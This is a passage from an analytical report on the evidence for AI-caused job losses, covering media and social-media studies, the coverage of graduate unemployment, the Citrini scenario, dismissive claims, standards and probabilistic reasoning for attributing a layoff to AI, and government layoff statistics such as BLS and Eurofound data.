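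Bose argues that larger audiences don't fully explain the gap, because it was still 2.69 after each score was divided by the logarithm of the account's follower count. Capital accounts had 9.3 times as many followers on average, but taking logarithms shrinks that difference to about 17 per cent. Dividing by the follower count itself reverses the result. Bose uses logarithms because large accounts get less engagement per follower, but the finding depends heavily on that choice.

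| Sample and measure | Capital side's average as a multiple of the labour side's |
|---|---|
| 96 posts from named accounts | 3.12 |
| The same, divided by the logarithm of followers | 2.69 |
| The same, average score divided by average followers | 0.34 |
| 392 posts found by searching for phrases | 1.09 |
| 647 posts on Reddit | 0.98 |

The sample of named accounts is also much narrower than it looks. The paper's average follower counts match exactly if Pichai wrote 49 of the capital posts, Altman wrote the other 12, and one journalist, Trung Phan, wrote all 35 labour posts. In that case, the study shows that the heads of Google and OpenAI got more likes and reposts than one technology writer, which provides very little evidence about laid-off workers.

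The search for phrases such as "AI took my job" probably came closer to capturing ordinary workers' posts, and it found no significant difference. Bose attributes this to spam, irony and news links among the results. That may be right, but finding the expected gap doesn't on its own make a method better. Bose also merged the search results with a larger collection from named accounts. The combined 763 posts gave a ratio of 4.18, but Bose did not report a follower adjustment for that figure.

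Attention is not agreement, either. The capital posts drew 23 times as many replies, and some of those people may have been objecting.

The mood on a platform can also change because different people start posting, even if nobody changes their mind. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 3.8 million posts from the two months after ChatGPT's launch. The posts became more critical mainly because the people who joined the discussion later were more sceptical. Programmers tended to join early and post positively, while people who write for a living tended to join later and be warier. An increase in negative posts is therefore weak evidence that job losses have grown.

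### Caution in North American news

News coverage of AI also differs between countries. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the moral of each article, reduce it to a few keywords and classify the article's portrayal of AI as positive, neutral or negative. They counted an article as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "privacy" or "trust".

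North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than articles from the other regions. The difference remained when Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn, and human raters found most of the keywords relevant. This is good evidence that these outlets differ, but weaker evidence about whole regions, since 700 of the 1,686 articles in the Chinese group came from China Daily, a state-owned newspaper.

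Piper and Pearman's explanation for the difference is less secure. They attribute most of it to a general negativity in North American news, because the gap fell to 5.0 points when they compared articles with the same tone. They also examined 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or had matched the search by accident, as "Air India" did. An estimated 41 per cent of these had a negative tone in North America, compared with between 15 and 25 per cent elsewhere. But the models were instructed to rate how an article portrayed AI even when it was about something else, so it is unclear what they rated in an article about an airline. In articles about AI, a negative portrayal of AI is also part of what makes an article cautionary, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the difference that needs explaining.

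The study's articles end in September 2024, before most of the coverage of AI layoffs, and it did not separate stories about jobs from those about privacy or elections. It also did not measure how much caution was warranted, so North American newspapers may be too worried about AI, or the others may be too relaxed.

### Clicks and shares

Editors have a commercial reason to prefer negative headlines, though the effect on any one reader is small. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 2.8 million clicks from 12,448 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story between 2013 and 2015. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent.

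The average click rate was only 1.39 per cent, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42 per cent, or three more clicks for every 10,000 times the site showed the headline. A large publisher that always keeps the headline that gets the most clicks could still drift towards negative ones.

In the experiment, headline words associated with sadness raised clicks, words associated with fear lowered them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that "apocalypse" will attract more readers than "slump". The clicks aren't evidence of accuracy either, because the story was the same under each headline.

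Matias (2024), who helped to publish the Upworthy archive, reported that 22 per cent of its tests may not have been properly randomised, probably because of a caching problem. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Evidence about sharing is less direct, because nobody assigned the wording at random. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Messages were shared 20 per cent more for each additional word that was both moral and emotional. The association was stronger among people on the same political side than between the two sides.

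Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the method to six other sets of tweets and found the effect in only two. They also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each message as a deliberately absurd test. In five of the six sets, this count predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. They argued that large collections of posts contain many meaningless correlations, and that the usual statistical checks may not remove them.

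Two of the original researchers and new colleagues later repeated the study on 849,266 messages, under a plan registered in advance. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a 15 per cent increase in sharing per word, and a 12 per cent increase when 27 studies were pooled. These results show that the pattern recurs, but not that the wording causes the extra sharing. When a company dismisses 10,000 people, the size of the event could make posts about it both angrier and more widely shared.

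The pattern also depends on the subject. In *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, each positive word in a tweet about a research article was associated with 7.5 per cent more retweets, while negative words made no clear difference. Applying the 12 per cent figure to posts about AI layoffs would be a guess.

### The graduate "job apocalypse"

The story that AI was taking graduates' jobs began with a real change in the figures. In April 2025 The Atlantic's *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market* reported that unemployment among recent American graduates had reached an unusually high 5.8 per cent. Derek Thompson offered three explanations and wrote, in the extract published by beSpacific, that "each might be a little bit true". The subtitle mentioned only one of them, calling the figures "a new sign that AI is competing with college grads".

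The New York Times went further a few weeks later, in an article that The Star reprinted as *For some recent graduates in the US, the AI job apocalypse* (2025). It opened with the claim that whole industries were "rapidly phasing out" graduates' jobs in favour of AI. Some of its most striking evidence came from two unnamed executives. One said his company had stopped hiring programmers below mid-level. The other said his startup employed one data scientist for tasks that had needed a team of 75 at his previous company. Readers could not check either story, and the second compares two companies, so it doesn't show what the startup would have done without AI.

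The reporter wrote that such anecdotes "don't add up to mass joblessness" and mentioned other possible causes, including a hiring slowdown at large technology companies. He also cited Oxford Economics, which saw signs that AI was displacing entry-level positions. In January 2026, the firm argued that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

Later versions dropped some of the caution. Jacobs's *Learn to plumb* repeated that the apocalypse "may already be here" but left out the headline's "for some recent graduates". A CBS headline, one of several listed in Truthdig's *About That ‘AI Job Apocalypse’*, stated that graduate unemployment was surging "as employers replace new hires with AI". A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described graduates as feeling the "first tremors" of an AI earthquake and quoted Julia Abbott, a psychology student who had applied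 for more than 200 jobs. The column acknowledged that her words came from an NBC News report on a slowing job market, and she did not mention AI in the quoted passage.

Truthdig points out that employers dismiss so many people every month that a reporter can find painful examples even when the economy is strong. Critics also questioned the statistics. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI* (2025) quotes the economist Noah Smith, who credited Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab with pointing out that most of the gap between new graduates and other workers had opened before generative AI existed.

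A year later, the figures had hardly changed. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that unemployment in June 2026 was 5.7 per cent among recent graduates and 4.1 per cent among all workers. AI had improved enormously in that time, which counts against treating the earlier 5.8 per cent as the start of a rapid collapse.

Thompson (2026), in *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*, said he had gone from blaming AI to not blaming it, and then through both positions again. His guest, the Atlantic writer Rogé Karma, described a general freeze in which employers dismiss few people but hire at the lowest rate since 2010. A freeze hurts people looking for a first job most, with or without AI. An Atlantic article that month, *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?*, called the AI explanation "wrong—or at least premature". Payroll data published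 that August showed young workers in AI-exposed jobs falling further behind, which fits "premature" better than "wrong".

### A scenario that became a warning

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Citrini wrote it as a memo from June 2028, looking back on a collapse in which AI agents had replaced many office workers. In the scenario, unemployment had reached 10.2 per cent and American share prices had fallen by 38 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, and the essay's introduction, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes "a scenario, not a prediction".

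Some reports changed the essay's meaning through their choice of verb. A day later, Turakhiya's *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* (2026) said the firm "warns" that such a crisis "is forming", which turns an assumption about the future into a claim about the present. The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) correctly called the essay a "thought experiment" in its introduction, but an AI-generated summary on the same page used "predicts".

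Share prices fell on the Monday after the essay's publication. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the primary reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously said the fall may have been "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Blaming the essay because prices fell after it appeared uses the same reasoning as blaming AI for a layoff because it followed a software purchase. Even if the essay frightened investors, their fear is not evidence that its scenario is likely. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

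Readers can still question whether each step in a scenario would follow from the last. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days.

Another viral essay that month, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), did mix observation with forecast. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, described giving AI a task, walking away and returning to finished work, which is evidence of what the software could do for him. He also made a forecast by comparing the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic upended daily life. Readers can accept his account of the software without accepting his forecast. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, agreed that AI could do complex tasks very quickly but called his other conclusions irresponsible.

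### "Admit AI is taking your job"

On 3 December 2026 Newsweek ran an article with a headline about states that require companies to "admit AI is taking your job". The word "admit" implies that AI is taking jobs, which is what the states are trying to find out. In the article, Giella reports that no New York layoff notice had cited AI in the first year. She says this could be because AI isn't driving the layoffs or because employers aren't reporting accurately.

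New York was also the only one of the three states with a year of results. Connecticut's rule was two months old, and California's had not yet taken effect. An accurate headline would have been "Three States Ask, or Will Ask, Whether AI Contributed to Layoffs," though it would probably have attracted fewer readers.

The article has two other weaknesses. It opens with employers using AI to screen job applicants, and its summary line is about companies that use AI to "hire and fire". But a company can use software to help choose whom to dismiss and then hire a human replacement, which is different from having software take over the dismissed person's work. The article also says employers "shed" more than 75,000 jobs in November, when Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted announced job cuts, which seem to have included all of Procter & Gamble's plan for the years to 2030.

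Someone who saw only the headline would believe that companies had admitted cutting jobs because of AI, though none had done so in the only state with a year of answers. This doesn't make Giella's reporting on the laws wrong.

### The same faults in dismissive claims

People who play down job losses also turn limited evidence into sweeping claims. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. According to Fortune (2026), its main argument is that alarmists assume the economy has a fixed amount of work, so anything a machine does leaves less for people. Economists call this assumption the lump-of-labour fallacy. The argument is a good reply to the claim that AI must reduce the total number of jobs, but it does not show that nobody will lose their job to AI.

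The essay also notes that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without catastrophic job losses. For most of that time, however, AI could not write a usable report or a working program. Calling future losses a fantasy on the basis of those years is also a forecast. It needs as much support as Citrini's scenario would if someone presented that scenario as a prediction.

Other writers treat a lack of visible change as proof. Rogelberg (2026) reported an economist's argument that graduates' poor prospects had causes besides AI, and wrote that "the proof" was how little unemployment data had changed after today's AI tools appeared. But the national unemployment rate would barely move even if AI really had caused every 2026 job cut attributed to it. EPI's *Class of 2026* makes the better argument that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work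 in jobs exposed to AI. That is evidence against AI as the main cause of the weak job market, but AI could still have made a general slowdown worse for graduates.

Smith (2025) went too far in the same way when he criticized the graduate stories. In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy*, he wrote carefully that AI had not yet had a "detectably" negative effect on the job market, and that this might change. But in his conclusion, as Truthdig quotes it, he wrote that the evidence was "very strongly" against the idea that AI was killing jobs for graduates, technology workers or "anyone, really". Liu, the map-data worker in Beijing, had lost his job the year before, and one documented case is enough to refute "anyone". Truthdig largely agreed with Smith but added that he might be overstating his case.

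The claim that AI-attributed cuts are only a pretext can also become stronger as it is repeated. Bose's paper on X reports that Altman said executives frequently use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway, which does not mean that every layoff attributed to AI is a pretext. The paper then cites a finding that more than 80 per cent of companies report no measurable productivity gain from AI. Even if that is correct, the companies cutting jobs could be among those that do report gains. Several pages later, the paper repeats the finding but adds that the same 80 per cent are "still using AI as justification for headcount reductions". For both versions, Bose cites a post on the blogging site Medium rather than the research itself.

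### Anger and accuracy

Strong language is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. In the Commonwealth Bank dispute, the angry union was right that calls were rising, and the bank's calm explanation for cutting 45 roles proved wrong. The union also made an accusation about the bank's motive, which needs separate evidence and remains unproven.

The same goes for Abbott, who told NBC News that she felt "pretty screwed". Her account is the best evidence of how she felt, and her applications would confirm whether she had tried for 200 jobs, but neither would show why employers turned her down. A newspaper columnist connected her search to AI, and checking that connection would require records from the employers.

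## Standards for attributing a job loss to AI

The table lists six things an investigator has to establish in a case of displacement, the records most likely to show each one, and what follows if there is no evidence for it. "Fatal" means that the claim can't count as a documented case, though it may still be true.

| What to establish | Where to look | If there is no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The employer, the role and the date | Contract, payslips, dismissal letter, last invoices | Fatal |
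| A specific AI system in use | Supplier's contract, launch notice, login records | Fatal |
| The system does the person's tasks | Workload records from before and after | Fatal |
| The right order of events | Dates of the launch, the decision to cut and the last day of work | Weakens the claim (fatal if the order is wrong) |
| Rival causes | Sales, budgets, contracts with foreign sites, earlier plans for cuts | Weakens the claim |
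| What happened to the work later | Job adverts, outsourcing contracts, colleagues' hours | Weakens the claim |

If the employer had no AI system in use, the loss was at most an anticipatory cut. Dismissals announced before a system is switched on can still fit displacement, for example if they are announced in March and the workers' notice ends in April, when the system starts. If the system doesn't start until October, either colleagues did the work for six months or nobody did. If the board approved the cut before anyone proposed the software, the jobs would probably have been cut even without it.

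An investigator who hasn't checked for other causes can still report that software took over the work, but can't say with much confidence that the job would have survived without the software. Another cause rules out that conclusion only if it would have ended the job by itself, as when a company closes a whole site because it has lost its main customer.

The later check should establish whether the employer rehired for the role, sent the work to a contractor or passed it to colleagues. Rehiring is ambiguous because the system may never have done the work, or may have done it badly for half a year until the employer gave up, in which case the first worker did lose the job to AI. The published account of the Hangzhou case covers most of the table but includes no such follow-up.

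### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing, which follows the steps from cause to outcome within one case, classifies evidence by what it can prove. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing does little to confirm it. If AI displaced a call centre's ten agents in March, for example, the system must have been answering calls by the time they left. Records showing that it launched the following October would rule out AI as the cause. A February launch would leave the explanation possible, but many companies launch software and dismiss people in the same quarter for unrelated reasons. Commonwealth Bank's claim that its voice bot had made 45 roles redundant failed a test of this kind, because the bank still needed people in those roles to answer calls.

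Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation and weakens its rivals "without definitively ruling them out", according to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods. Suppose the centre's records show that staff answered 5,000 routine calls a week until the launch and 500 a week afterwards, while customers rang as often as before and no other site took the calls. That would be hard to explain unless the system had taken over the work. Failing the test only weakens the explanation, since the company may, for instance, have deleted its call records.

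Rival explanations can sometimes both be true. A contract with a foreign call centre, signed the same month, would be strong evidence of offshoring, but the foreign staff and the software could each have taken some of the calls. Evidence rarely confirms one explanation and rules out all the others.

### How far one piece of evidence should move a judgment

Bayes' rule, which gave the right answers for the engineers and lawyers, also shows how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's estimate of the odds that AI caused a job loss. The investigator multiplies the prior odds by the probability of the evidence if AI was the cause, then divides by its probability if AI was not.

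Suppose an investigator starts with a 20 per cent chance that AI caused a particular job loss, or odds of 1 to 4. The employer blames AI in a press release. If employers are twice as likely to publish such a release when AI was the cause as when it was not, the odds double to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent. If the investigator instead has a workload record that is ten times as likely when AI was the cause, the odds become 10 to 4, or 71 per cent.

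Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of 20 to 4, or a probability of 83 per cent, but only if they are independent. If the press office wrote its release from the same workload record, the release adds nothing and the probability stays at 71 per cent. A failed hoop test has a likelihood ratio close to zero, and a ratio of one-fiftieth would cut the original 20 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

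These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability. From 5 per cent, the same workload record would raise the probability to only 34 per cent. An investigator who started from the 21 per cent of announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026, and then added the employer's press release, would be using the same kind of evidence twice, because both consist of employers' claims.

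### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Governments have faced a similar problem with trade. Under the Trade Act of 1974, the US Department of Labor investigated whether foreign competition had cost groups of workers their jobs, and certified those who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance, mainly retraining and income support. The department's authority to certify new groups lapsed in July 2022.

A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state official could petition for an investigation. The petition had to name each petitioner, the firm and its address, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. The department then had to obtain information from the firm. In some cases it also asked customers whether they had switched to imports.

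When a firm had moved work abroad, the workers had to show that they had lost their jobs or were about to, that people abroad now provided what the workers used to provide, and that this shift had "contributed importantly" to the loss. The statute defines such a cause as one that is important but not necessarily more important than any other. This would be a workable legal test for displacement by AI if "an AI system" replaced "people abroad", and an employer with several reasons for a cut would not have to pick one. But it is looser than a counterfactual test, because software could contribute importantly to the loss of a job that falling demand would have ended anyway.

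The reliability of the department's findings depended on how well it investigated. In 2003 the U.S. Court of International Trade held that the department lacked substantial evidence for denying help to former employees of the chemical company Rohm & Haas, and ordered it to investigate further. In a 2009 case about the textile-fibre maker Invista, the court repeated that the department must meet "a threshold requirement of reasonable inquiry". Because the process has no opposing party and exists to help workers, the department also had to investigate with the utmost regard for the workers' interests.

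Such problems continued in 2017, when the U.S. Court of International Trade, in *Former Employees of Geokinetics, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor*, sent a denial back to the Labor Department, which had already reconsidered the case once. These rulings don't show how often the department was wrong, because most workers it turned down never sued.

### Mass Layoff Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used to ask employers why they had laid people off. BLS's *The Mass Layoff Statistics Program* describes the procedure. When at least 50 people claimed unemployment insurance against one employer within five weeks, the state waited 30 days and then contacted the employer. If at least 50 workers had been laid off for more than 30 days, the interviewer asked the employer how many it had laid off, what work they did, whether it expected to recall them, and why it had let them go.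 The bureau sorted the answers into 25 reasons and could record a primary and a secondary one.

BLS's *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013) covers 6,500 layoffs in which 1,257,212 people lost their jobs. Employers attributed ten of those layoffs, involving 1,613 people, or 0.13 per cent of the total, to automation or technological advances. That figure is no guide to the present, because it dates from long before language models could do office work. But the report does show a problem with relying on employers' explanations. In another 1,000 layoffs, involving 198,255 people, the employer refused to give a reason or did not know it. That is more than 120 times as many people as in the layoffs attributed to automation.

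Even if every reason employers gave was correct, automation's true share could have been anywhere from 0.13 to 15.9 per cent. Some employers may also have reported automation as reorganisation or cost-cutting, which together covered 76,105 people. The bureau made cost-cutting a separate reason only in 2007, when it revised its list, and BLS's *Improvements to Mass Layoff Economic Reasons* (2007) warns that later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

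The programme handled offshoring better. Until 2004 it recorded a move overseas only if the employer named it as the reason for a layoff. After that, interviewers asked every employer, except in seasonal and holiday layoffs, whether it had moved work to another site or company. If it had, they asked whether the work had gone abroad and "How many of the layoffs were a result of this relocation?" A similar question about software would separate the ten jobs the call centre lost to AI from the other 20, if the manager knew the answer and was willing to give it.

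Thirty days is too soon to know what happened to the work. In 2012, employers expected to recall workers after 38 per cent of layoffs, excluding seasonal and holiday ones, so many of those jobs might have come back. The interviews also missed small layoffs and contractors. The bureau ended the programme in 2013 to help meet government-wide spending cuts.

Congress has since encouraged the bureau to evaluate AI's effect on the economy, including "job loss, creation, and displacement", according to a letter published by the Office of Sen. Young. In August, Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reported that the department had turned to technology companies for information about how businesses are adopting AI. Such data could help establish that a system is in use, but it would not show why an employer dismissed someone. Some of the companies supplying the data also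 sell AI.

### Eurofound's restructuring monitor

Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, has tracked large job cuts and expansions since 2002. Its correspondents search the business press every day for announcements that involve at least 100 jobs, or at least a tenth of the workforce at a site with more than 250 people. Eurofound's *Methodology* explains that staff compare news sources but do not question the company or the unions. Staff record the numbers the company first announced and update the record if the press reports a change.

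Each Eurofound record has a single "type", such as bankruptcy, offshoring or internal restructuring. None of the types is technology, so AI can appear only in the written description. Eurofound's *DeepL, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026) records that the translation company DeepL cut about a quarter of its roughly 1,000 jobs in May. The description mentions that the company's focus on AI translation prompted a shift to smaller teams, but a table of types would list the case only as an internal restructuring.

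Eurofound's *IT sector in focus* (2026) searched the descriptions of more than 32,000 restructurings for AI keywords and found only 164 matches, about 0.5 per cent. It concluded that the restructuring monitor offers little evidence of a wave of AI restructuring. But most of the records date from before ChatGPT, and the researchers extracted the data in February 2026, before most of the year's announcements. The keywords also included "machine learning" and "big data", and until 2024 the matches were mostly companies creating jobs. AI began to appear in job cuts in 2025, and Eurofound could not tell whether it was the real cause or a pretext.

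A keyword match can also overstate AI's role. Eurofound's *Announced net employment effects of restructuring mentioning AI* (2026) counts every job in a case that mentions AI, even if AI was one factor among several. It also repeats press errors. Eurofound describes Salesforce as cutting 4,000 jobs in September 2025, although that figure was the drop in one team's headcount.

The monitor mostly misses small firms, and dramatic events get more attention than gradual ones. *Tracking euro area labour market developments through restructuring announcements* (Foroni and Papadatos, 2026) found that manufacturing accounted for 37 per cent of the affected jobs but only 24 per cent of employment in firms with 50 or more staff. Companies also tend to cut jobs all at once and hire gradually. Since 2005, euro-area announcements have averaged about 52,000 job losses and 33,000 gains a quarter, although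 total employment rose over the period.

### From cases to totals

A count of AI job losses needs a rule, set in advance, for which cases to include. The Office of Rep. Foushee (2025) listed nearly 48,000 cuts at the delivery company UPS, 14,000 at Amazon and more than 13,000 at Verizon among the key findings of a report on AI and jobs. It described the UPS cuts as part of a turnaround plan. Counting all three as AI losses would give about 75,000, well above the 54,836 cuts that all American employers attributed to AI that year.

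The best way to choose cases is to sample them at random. Suppose a state received 4,000 layoff notices last year, and a researcher draws 200 of them and applies the six-item table to each. If AI displaced workers in ten, the estimate is 5 per cent, or 200 of the 4,000 notices. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly range from about 100 to 360. The researcher should also publish the number of unresolved cases. If there were 30, AI could have played a part in as many as 40 of the 200, or 20 per cent.

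Any total of AI job losses also needs a denominator that fits the question. Dividing AI losses by all layoffs gives AI's share of layoffs, while dividing the AI losses in an occupation by everyone who works in it gives a worker's risk. Some groups are hard to count in either figure. Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, notes that unemployment-insurance data miss independent contractors, and that states don't share layoff notices with the federal government. A freelance translator whose agency sends her fewer documents is in neither source, so a researcher would have to find people like her another way, perhaps by surveying translators.

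Double counting is easy when one event produces several announcements. Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts worldwide in October 2025, then proposed 1,200 redundancies in Spain, which it reduced to 920 after negotiations. A careless list could include all three numbers. Eurofound avoids this by including only national announcements, not multinational ones, in its totals, but it then misses jobs when a company doesn't say which countries they are in. A list can also count a planned cut twice, once when the company announces it and again when people leave.

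Totals should also keep different grades of evidence apart. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) labels its sources as measured, pilot or vendor claim, industry estimate, or forecast. By those labels, Klarna's 700 agents would be a vendor claim and Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 a forecast, so adding them together would make little sense. The labels reflect how someone arrived at a number, however, not whether AI caused the job losses. An accurate count of dismissals would be "measured" even if AI had nothing to do with them.

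### Workers who fear being named

Asking for an identifiable employer, role and date could expose workers to retaliation. A person who still works for the company, needs a reference or has signed a confidentiality agreement may reasonably refuse to appear on a public list. If only people without such risks come forward, the documented cases will be unrepresentative.

But somebody can check a case without publishing all its details. A court, a statistical agency or a university could examine the dismissal letter and the workload records, then publish the type of job, the month, the kind of system and which of the six items it had confirmed. The Hangzhou court did something close to this. BLS did too, in its own way, when employers gave its interviewers the details and it withheld any figure that failed its disclosure rules. *Reason for layoff*, the last quarterly BLS table, withholds the automation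 figures for early 2013 under those rules.

Confidentiality rules that protect small groups will tend to hide rare causes of job loss, and automation was one. Confidentiality also means that readers have to trust whoever did the checking, as in the Hangzhou case. A second checker with access to the same file would help, as would keeping the file for a year or two so that someone can find out whether the employer rehired. If the company had only one person in that role, removing the worker's name may not be enough to hide their identity, and the published account may have to leave out the employer too.

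### Employers who hide the reason

Strict standards may also favour employers that conceal what they are doing, because workers can't produce workload records that only the company holds. When IBM announced a restructuring in France in February 2026, union representatives called AI a "hidden motive", kept quiet because the public dislikes job losses caused by it, according to Eurofound's *IBM France, Internal restructuring in France* (2026). The unions might be wrong about the motive, and one of them also complained that IBM was moving work to cheaper centres abroad.

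Because employers may conceal AI's role in a job loss, their silence is only weak evidence that AI was not the cause. Suppose employers mention AI in 40 per cent of cases where it caused the job loss and in 20 per cent of other cases. A mention then doubles the odds that AI was the cause, while silence lowers an initial probability of 20 per cent only to about 16 per cent. But if a mention raises the probability, silence must lower it at least slightly. Someone who treats an employer's announcement as proof that AI was the cause, and its silence as proof of a cover-up, would blame AI whatever the employer did.

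A better answer to concealment is to let the standard of proof depend on the decision. Let *F* be the harm done by acting on a false claim and *M* the harm done by failing to act on a true one. It makes sense to act when the probability *p* that the claim is true satisfies:

$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$

If refusing retraining to a displaced worker is three times as bad as giving it to somebody who lost a job for another reason, the threshold is 25 per cent, and the press release alone is enough to meet it. If wrongly fining an employer is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one off, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the press release and the workload record together are not enough. People will disagree about how bad these harms are, but they can then do so openly.

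Legislators can also make the evidence easier to get. One New York bill, for example, would require employers to name the system and the tasks it will take over. If an employer refuses to give an agency records it must legally keep, the agency has reason to suspect that they contain damaging evidence. Refusing a journalist's request is a much weaker sign, because companies routinely do that.

An agency can reasonably help workers who may have lost their jobs to AI, but it should not report them all as displaced by AI without stronger evidence. If it paid for retraining whenever the probability that AI was the cause reached 25 per cent, three out of four workers right at that threshold would have lost their jobs for some other reason.
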